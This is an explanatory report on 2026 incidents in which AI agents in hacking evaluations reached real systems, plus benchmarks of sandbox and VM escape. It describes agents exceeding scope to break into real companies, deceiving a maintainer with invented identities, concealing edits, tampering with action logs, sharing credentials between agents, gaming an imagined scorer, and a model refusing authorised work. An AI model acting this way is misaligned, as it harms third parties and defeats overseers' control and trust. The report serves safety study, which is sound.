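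The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, of about two days, and the extra time changed the findings. During the first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three in that set. OpenAI's larger check suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

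For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators estimate that the agents in them produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The investigators learned only then that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. This tampering took the form of small tests, which the investigators found in about 7% of the transcripts. The public would probably not know about it if OpenAI had kept to its original plan.

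OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public account of the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, but they have not published a separate account.

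OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them quote only thirty extracts from the agents' chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase others, and it removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more direct.

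Another weakness is that the investigators relied on an AI model to do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read in six days. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators checked what they could, but they cannot rule out that the model misled them. Their counts of agents and messages rest largely on simple text searches, so they deserve more confidence than the findings about the agents' goals.

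Critics blamed OpenAI for the terms and objected to it taking credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies did not agree to it. The comparison suits serious incidents, because an air-crash investigator does not need the airline's permission to ask why somebody ignored a warning. But no law gave METR and Redwood such powers in July, and if they had insisted on having them, they might have had no access at all.

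OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

### How the two accounts differ

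OpenAI and the investigators agree on much of what went wrong, including impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared message board that made each agent more dangerous. They disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and reported that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its technical report also presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. The investigators, however, concluded that most agents were looking for information about the scorer. The agents had already found a general way to produce correct flags, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about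 how to pass this check.

To test this, the investigators had their AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was labeled the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Nobody checked these labels closely, so the exact split is uncertain. The investigators' explanation still seems the better one, because it accounts for why agents that already had the answer kept going. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its public summary, which makes the emphasis of its technical report harder to understand.

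The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained their flags, so they could have submitted them on the first night and received full marks. There might then have been no attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded a very high score for hacking skill that the agents had not shown on those tasks, without a break-in to make the cheating visible.

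The motive also matters for prevention. If the agents were only looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. But agents trying to satisfy an imagined examiner may keep searching even after they find the answer, and a designer cannot easily predict what they will imagine.

The agents' pursuit of a high score does not explain everything they did either. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt to collect information for others. One agent considering this wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes its training in teamwork carried over to situations where it had not approved any teamwork. This is plausible, since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, but the investigators had no mandate to examine the training.

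The most important disagreement may be over how unusual the incident was. OpenAI's technical report calls it "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The investigators could not judge this because the agreed scope excluded the question of a broader pattern. But OpenAI's own evidence counts against that description. Although an attack by 700 agents was new, the behaviour behind it had been appearing in OpenAI's systems since May, when agents began improvising message boards in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

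OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra used the same phrase in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it "might be the last one we get".

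## Tests that reached the internet by accident or by design

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. By late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations from test environments run by the same outside firm. UK AISI had also caught agents targeting real people in one of its own tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, none of these agents had to defeat a barrier to get online. The connection was open by mistake in the developers' cases, and AISI had opened it on purpose.

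### Anthropic's four incidents

Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers before release, built the capture-the-flag exercises in which all four of Anthropic's incidents happened. Each exercise had a fictional target. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. The prompts also didn't list the systems in scope or limit where the models could look for the flag. So when a model reached a real website, Anthropic had in effect told it that the site must be fake and given it no rule against attacking the site.

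Of the three incidents Anthropic found first, it considered the damage caused by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched beyond that target, found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. Three other runs of the exercise went much the same way. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It generally assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

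Claude Mythos 5 tried to win an exercise by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It noted early on that if the registry were real, this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that everything around it was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. It spent most of the session getting an account with the registry, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for an hour or less, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise, and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

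An internal research model lost its target partway through a test because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for it and ended up on the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether what it had found was real. After spending about 50,000 tokens on the question, it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

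The oldest incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It identified the problem and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

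In three of the four incidents, the trouble began after the intended target had disappeared or had resisted a very long attack. This resembles the pattern in ExploitGym, where the agents that turned to the message board were stuck on unsolved tasks. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because Anthropic does not know whether the exercise's designers intended something like the package attack as a solution. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, which suggests that giving models a working way to quit would be an easy precaution.

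### The transcript searches

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to read the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests the day the search began, and by the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

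The search was quick but missed some runs in which the model had also had internet access. Staff came across the transcripts of these runs in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and discovered the January incident among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

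This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another incident of the same kind. The search found all four known cases again, which is a useful check on the method, though four is a small number and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search was probably weakest where a model had given a persuasive innocent explanation of its actions, because the second stage relied on Claude's judgement, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors. Anthropic also did not publish a count of milder cases, so the result does not show how often its models touched outside systems in less harmful ways.

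### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while believing, wrongly but arguably reasonably, that their surroundings were simulated. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

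On 9 September, Anthropic published a much less forgiving assessment that now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before and did not think the incidents revealed a new kind of failure.

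The change came mainly because Anthropic stopped taking the models' written reasoning at face value. Anthropic acknowledged that its July account had been too confident about the models' beliefs because it had relied only on what the models said. For the second assessment, its researchers also questioned the models at different points in the transcripts, reran them with altered evidence and examined their internal activity.

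The result for Mythos 5 was especially damaging to the July account. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original could ignore the question. But the original usually did address it, describing what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet but hardly ever did so during its task.

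Anthropic also had to give up much of its optimism about the research model. When researchers reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but its good behaviour in the original run seems to have been at least partly luck.

The four cases differ in how worrying they are. Opus 4.7 openly acknowledged that its target was real, and its main failing was that it never checked whether it had permission. Anthropic is least concerned about the early Opus 4.6, which had tried to quit, although Anthropic has studied that incident in less depth. Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. Even in July, Anthropic remarked that a human contestant going to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

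Anthropic's two judgements about what caused the harm can both be right, since it took both an open connection and a model that would use it. The choice between them matters more for deciding what to fix. Closing the connection makes one test environment safe, but customers often give released agents internet access, and then the developer has to rely on the model's behaviour and other safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the product's filters are on. That is reasonable for attacks on this scale, but less reassuring about a model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, which could affect many other kinds of task.

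METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are far broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research for the Hugging Face investigation. In October, Abdullahi (2026) described a further expansion of METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

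METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026, although the eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement ended in early November. For now, nearly all the evidence for the harsher judgement comes from Anthropic. The exception is the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released so that others can check Anthropic's interpretation.

### AISI's open-internet test

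AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. A false statement that they were offline therefore cannot explain what they did. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models through two cyber ranges in 122 runs, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), which had a model in the test, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope.

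In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, about 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is too large to dismiss, but the percentages are rough because most of the actions came from a single agent's long effort and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

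One agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, some containing malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research.

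AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It gives much of the credit to the maintainer and to a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. It adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The agents also shared resources across runs and across developers. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI's agents could exchange material on any website that let them post, whereas the agents in OpenAI's July incident had needed a shared package service.

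In September, Anthropic had taken some comfort that the models in its four incidents neither coordinated with other agents nor tried to conceal what they had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did both. Anthropic's October assessment of that test found serious overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

AISI made operational mistakes too. In some runs, a fault in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so this fault explains only part of the misbehaviour. AISI did not tell the agents what internet use was allowed, and did not forbid social engineering. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits that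 it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Even so, AISI's case is better evidence of misalignment than most of Anthropic's four. The network worked as AISI intended, the prompt described the scope, and inventing people to deceive a stranger makes little sense as an attack on a simulated network. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term fits because the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given, but by means that nobody would have approved. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

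AISI also caught the problem much sooner than the developers caught theirs. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Evaluation staff began checking within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. However, the security team found the problem through general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. The activity had gone on for up to three days by the time of the alert.

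### One evaluator, several developers

The other developers' cases all involved Irregular. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular about its findings, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. OpenAI's model had been told it was offline, but the environment was connected to the internet, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August.

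Meta confirmed its case a day later, after *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold). Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was the same kind as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give further details. Meta has not said publicly when the attack happened, how many runs were involved or how the model responded to signs that its target was real.

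Google's incidents happened in May, and the company confirmed them on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a Gemini model that used basic techniques to break into three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise. The exercise's fictional company again shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real, and it reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

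Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the name clash arose. The firm normally checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real business or website, but it missed this domain, which was not widely known. In the exercise, models had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular gave them the target's name and the internal addresses where they should look. The models stayed at those addresses in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps.

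Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to read transcripts. Automatic monitoring is also difficult, because ordinary monitors flag almost everything a model does in a legitimate hacking test. A monitor with a list of permitted addresses could at least have flagged traffic to any other address, even if it didn't look like an attack.

The reason the environment was online is less clear. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. Anthropic uses the same word but also describes "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular considers controlled internet access critical to some realistic tests, and says one of its main lessons is to agree more clearly with customers on how each exercise is set up. Someone familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and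 safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. Part of the failure may therefore have been that each side assumed the other was controlling that access. A technical check might not catch this, because it would pass a connection that one side thought was supposed to be open.

Irregular and Anthropic also give conflicting accounts of how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and regards the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular's description fits the Opus 4.7 case and seems to fit OpenAI's and Google's, but it does not explain the PyPI package or the research model that lost its target. The open internet connection seems to have been a wider problem than the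 name clash.

Four companies with separate models and safety teams had the same kind of incident because they had bought tests from the same supplier, Irregular. Sharing a supplier also helped spread the warning. Once Anthropic had found its cases, Irregular could check the same exercises for its other customers, and it had contacted the affected developers by the end of July. If each company had built its own tests, the others might not have learned of a fault at one until somebody published it.

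Irregular does not believe that the name-clash incident shows anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. Its view on capabilities is persuasive, since the real site lacked several common protections and most leading models could break into it. Its view on behaviour is harder to accept, because in what appears to be the same kind of exercise, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company and Gemini stopped. Nobody outside the companies can check how robust that difference is, and Anthropic's experience with its research model is a reason not to read too much into one instance of a model stopping.

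### How often this happens

The cases differ in how the agents got online and, even more, in how long they went unnoticed. The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face is included for comparison.

| Case | Route to the internet | Who detected it | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Escape | Hugging Face first; OpenAI later linked it to its own test | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
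| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research model | Open path | Anthropic, by searching transcripts | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Open path | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| OpenAI: test at Irregular | Open path | Irregular, which notified OpenAI | Not published |
| Meta: test at Irregular | Open path | Not published | Not published |
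| Google: test at Irregular | Open path | Not published; developers were notified in late July | Two to three months |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Permitted access | AISI's security team | Up to three days |

Detection took days when someone was watching systems or network traffic, and months when it depended on someone deciding to reread old transcripts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in Scientific American. He distinguished escapes from accidental and deliberate access but saw a lack of monitoring as their common failure. Victims did not reliably raise the alarm either. PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package within the hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own search.

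The figures in these reports are not comparable, so they can't be combined into a single failure rate. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found about one in 23,500 runs, and AISI found one in 12. AISI's agents all had internet access and faced a very hard task, whereas Anthropic's total included every run that could have been online. AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. Anthropic's figure is also out of date, because the January incident came from transcripts that the first search had missed.

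The number of victims is also uncertain, because adding up the organisations in each developer's announcement could count the same company several times. Irregular acknowledges that models from several of its customers attacked the same domain. In the Opus 4.7 case, Anthropic found traces in the real company's system that it suspects other AI agents left.

The cluster of announcements in the summer of 2026 does not prove that incidents had suddenly become more common. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its attack, and Irregular's other customers learned of their cases soon afterwards. Without that chain of events, the January incident would probably have remained unknown. More capable models may well be causing more incidents, as AISI fears, but the dates on which companies found or announced them cannot show whether this is happening.

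Companies can also leave incidents they know about out of voluntary reports. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. If Google first heard in late July, as Irregular's account suggests, it kept quiet for about seven weeks, though it might have done so for longer without the press. OpenAI faced similar criticism in September over agents that turned a public wiki into a message board for tips on cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not say when it learned of this and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

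A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Mandatory disclosure would reveal the incidents that companies already know about. No developer has published all three of the figures that outsiders would also need to estimate how many remain undiscovered: the number of runs with a live internet connection, the number of those runs that someone searched for incidents, and the share of incidents planted to test the search that it caught.

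## Testing the sandbox itself

Developers can look for weaknesses in a sandbox before an incident by telling a capable agent to break out. The agent may succeed, so a safe test needs a second sandbox around the first. In one Anthropic evaluation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to get around a sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*, the model obtained wider internet access and sent the message. It reportedly also posted details of its exploit on public websites, though contacting the researcher did not require this.

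### A sandbox inside a sandbox

In March 2026, researchers at UK AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of escape tasks with this nested design. For each attempt, the harness starts a virtual machine, puts a flag in its file system and starts a container inside the virtual machine. The agent can run commands only in the container. If it escapes the container and reads the flag, it is still inside the virtual machine, whose outer boundary has no known flaws.

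Each of the 18 scenarios contains a deliberate weakness of a documented type, such as a misconfiguration, an excessive privilege or an unpatched flaw. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. A security expert rated the scenarios from 1, for those a professional would solve in under ten minutes, to 5, for those that would take one to two hours, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. The researchers also wrote a working solution for every scenario, which rules out impossible tasks, a major problem in ExploitGym.

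The agent is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. The scores therefore measure its ability to escape, and simulated tests of behaviour are needed to examine whether a model would cross a boundary without being told to. Nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it.

The nested design protects the computer that runs the test, but not the internet. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* reports that the agents had a live internet connection, though no search tools. After AISI's own experience with open internet access in July, anyone repeating the test with a current model would have good reason to disable the connection.

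### How often models got out

The researchers first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at every scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5 elsewhere. Smaller models escaped much less often, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in 16%. The two leading models escaped reliably from the easiest scenarios and in 40% of attempts at the middle level, but never at the two hardest levels.

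Many attempts cost only about a dollar. The success rate rose roughly logarithmically with the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. When the researchers told two models which weakness was present, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5's hardly changed. For some models, then, finding the weakness is a large part of the difficulty, but an operator can't rely on that difficulty for protection.

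AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed flaw. Such flaws are still a concern, because the easiest weaknesses to exploit are also the most likely to appear in hastily built test harnesses and developer tools.

These results were out of date within two months of publication. By then, the researchers had tested newer models with 40 times the token budget, and Mythos Preview had solved all 18 scenarios at least once. The paper compares this 100% with Opus 4.5's 56%, which exaggerates the improvement because the 56% is a share of individual attempts and comes from the smaller budget. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, or 84%. That is still a large improvement, and it includes scenarios that no model had solved in March. By comparison, the best scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, took about 18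 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time it had crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Three other new models failed 30 to 32 times each, and about half to two-thirds of those failures involved crashes. The researchers count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's run. The crash of Artifactory alerted OpenAI's staff in July, but only after agents had controlled Artifactory for a week.

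A low escape rate can also mean that the model gave up early or refused the task. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, well below the rate for the older GPT-5. In the transcripts, it gave up before its budget ran out in about 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language refusing the task, often until someone confirmed that it was authorised. This is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers suggest, which is that changes in training may have weakened the model's skills as an agent. An operator who tested a sandbox only with GPT-5.2 would have thought the sandbox stronger than it was.

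During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag in the test environment. Two used default credentials in the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the one the scenario was about. The designers found these shortcuts by reading transcripts and then closed them.

### Known and unknown flaws

SandboxEscapeBench gives operators good evidence about whether a model can find and use known kinds of weakness, but almost none about whether a well-built sandbox has undiscovered flaws. The researchers deliberately limited it to known flaws because a fixed set makes scores comparable between models. They also left out escapes from virtual machines.

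*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) draws the same distinction. SandboxEscapeBench measures what an agent can do with an existing flaw, while a sandbox's engineering determines how many flaws exist and how easily an agent can reach them. The paper also notes that no equivalent benchmark yet tests agents against stronger sandbox types, such as gVisor or Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines.

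The benchmark also leaves out most of what surrounds a container. Even a flawless container would not have prevented OpenAI's July escape through Artifactory or the incidents at Irregular.

An earlier set of tasks did include a container with no planted flaw. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it, as the designers expected. This is weak evidence that the container was secure because, as the documentation warns, a "contained" result can mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never made a successful attempt. In another task, the weakness was present, but three models failed because the container lacked files they needed for the attack.

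Virtual machines are harder to escape, but the strongest models can now get out of some of them. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a tester at the security firm describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape an ordinary virtual machine. The tester counts three escapes, at first through disclosed flaws and finally with the help of several previously unknown flaws that the model found. Counting the first escape is generous, because that attempt crashed the host machine before the model could retrieve the flag.

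The agent had some advantages over a confined agent, because it ran on the host machine, worked in the virtual machine remotely and could read research papers online. Even so, the result weakens the assumption behind nested tests, which are safe only if the model being tested cannot escape the outer layer. SandboxEscapeBench can use several kinds of virtual machine as its outer layer, including the kind that GPT-5.6-Cyber defeated.

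In the experiment, the agent also found flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. The tester had installed every update offered for that version of Linux, but those updates did not include the fixes. An operator can therefore install every update offered and still run software with publicly known weaknesses.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduced the finding with the words "It won't work". That is fair for ordinary virtual machines but too broad for virtual machines in general. When the same model attacked Firecracker, it crashed the computer but did not escape. The tester thinks it might have escaped with more time, but considers Firecracker a much harder target. One tester's failed attack does not show that Firecracker is secure, but it does suggest that a smaller, purpose-built barrier is worth the effort.

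### What agents can learn from inside

An agent can also learn a good deal about a sandbox without leaving it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AISI's own research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all traffic out of the sandbox except to the internal services that connected the agent to language models.

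The OpenClaw agent identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also identified the cloud provider and hardware, and pieced together how AISI routes and authenticates its calls to models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models AISI had fine-tuned, and the agent used those names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

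AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. This is Lampson's problem in reverse, because AISI had to list every detail the agent could learn from, rather than every channel through which information could get out. The software needs many of those details, such as network settings, to work.

Such leaks matter partly because an agent could use them to plan an escape, or pass them to an outside service that the test allows it to contact. They can also distort the results, because an agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenClaw, for example, correctly concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Removing more details may not help, because AISI found that an unusually empty environment can also tip off the agent.

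OpenClaw had instructions to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can find out, not how often agents investigate unprompted. Making tests indistinguishable from the real world also makes it harder for models to recognise when they have reached real systems, as the models in Anthropic's incidents needed to do.

### Developers' tests of their own sandboxes

After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that no model had broken through the company's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. The monitors did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, but this did not compromise any systems outside the sandbox.

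The result suggests that configuration mistakes are more common than broken barriers, at least at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the barriers would survive a determined attack. Most agents in an ordinary evaluation have no reason to attack the sandbox, so a large collection of transcripts may contain few serious attempts. A monitor may also miss some of them.

Anthropic has also used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. It expanded this work after July by telling unreleased models to try to escape from its virtualisation software. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the models made or how many weaknesses they found, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how demanding these tests were.

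Anthropic now asks outside partners to run a similar test before they evaluate its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The model analyses the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

The model being evaluated is a sensible choice for testing the sandbox, because the sandbox has to withstand that model's skill. But the model may overlook a flaw, or give up early as GPT-5.2 did, so adding a model from another developer would make the check more independent.

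### What a clean result proves

Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox "at length", because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. The rarer the failure a tester wants to rule out, the more runs the test needs. If *n* independent runs are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%. At any higher rate, the tester would probably have seen a failure. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

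A thousand clean runs therefore support a claim that the sandbox fails less than about once in 330 runs. A tester needs about 300,000 clean runs to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000. That is more than twice the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched for break-ins. At a dollar each, 300,000 runs would cost $300,000, but the runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted ten hours or more, and tests of that length would cost far more.

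A test with very few runs can't rule out a high escape rate. SandboxEscapeBench gives a model five attempts at each scenario. If the model fails all five, its true escape rate in that scenario could still be as high as 45%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5). The 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for so few runs.

Anthropic's six break-ins occurred at a rate of about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only six events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, even assuming that the runs were independent and the search found every break-in.

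Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, so its count is a minimum. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. A tester whose monitor catches only half of all failures needs about 600,000 clean runs, instead of 300,000, to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

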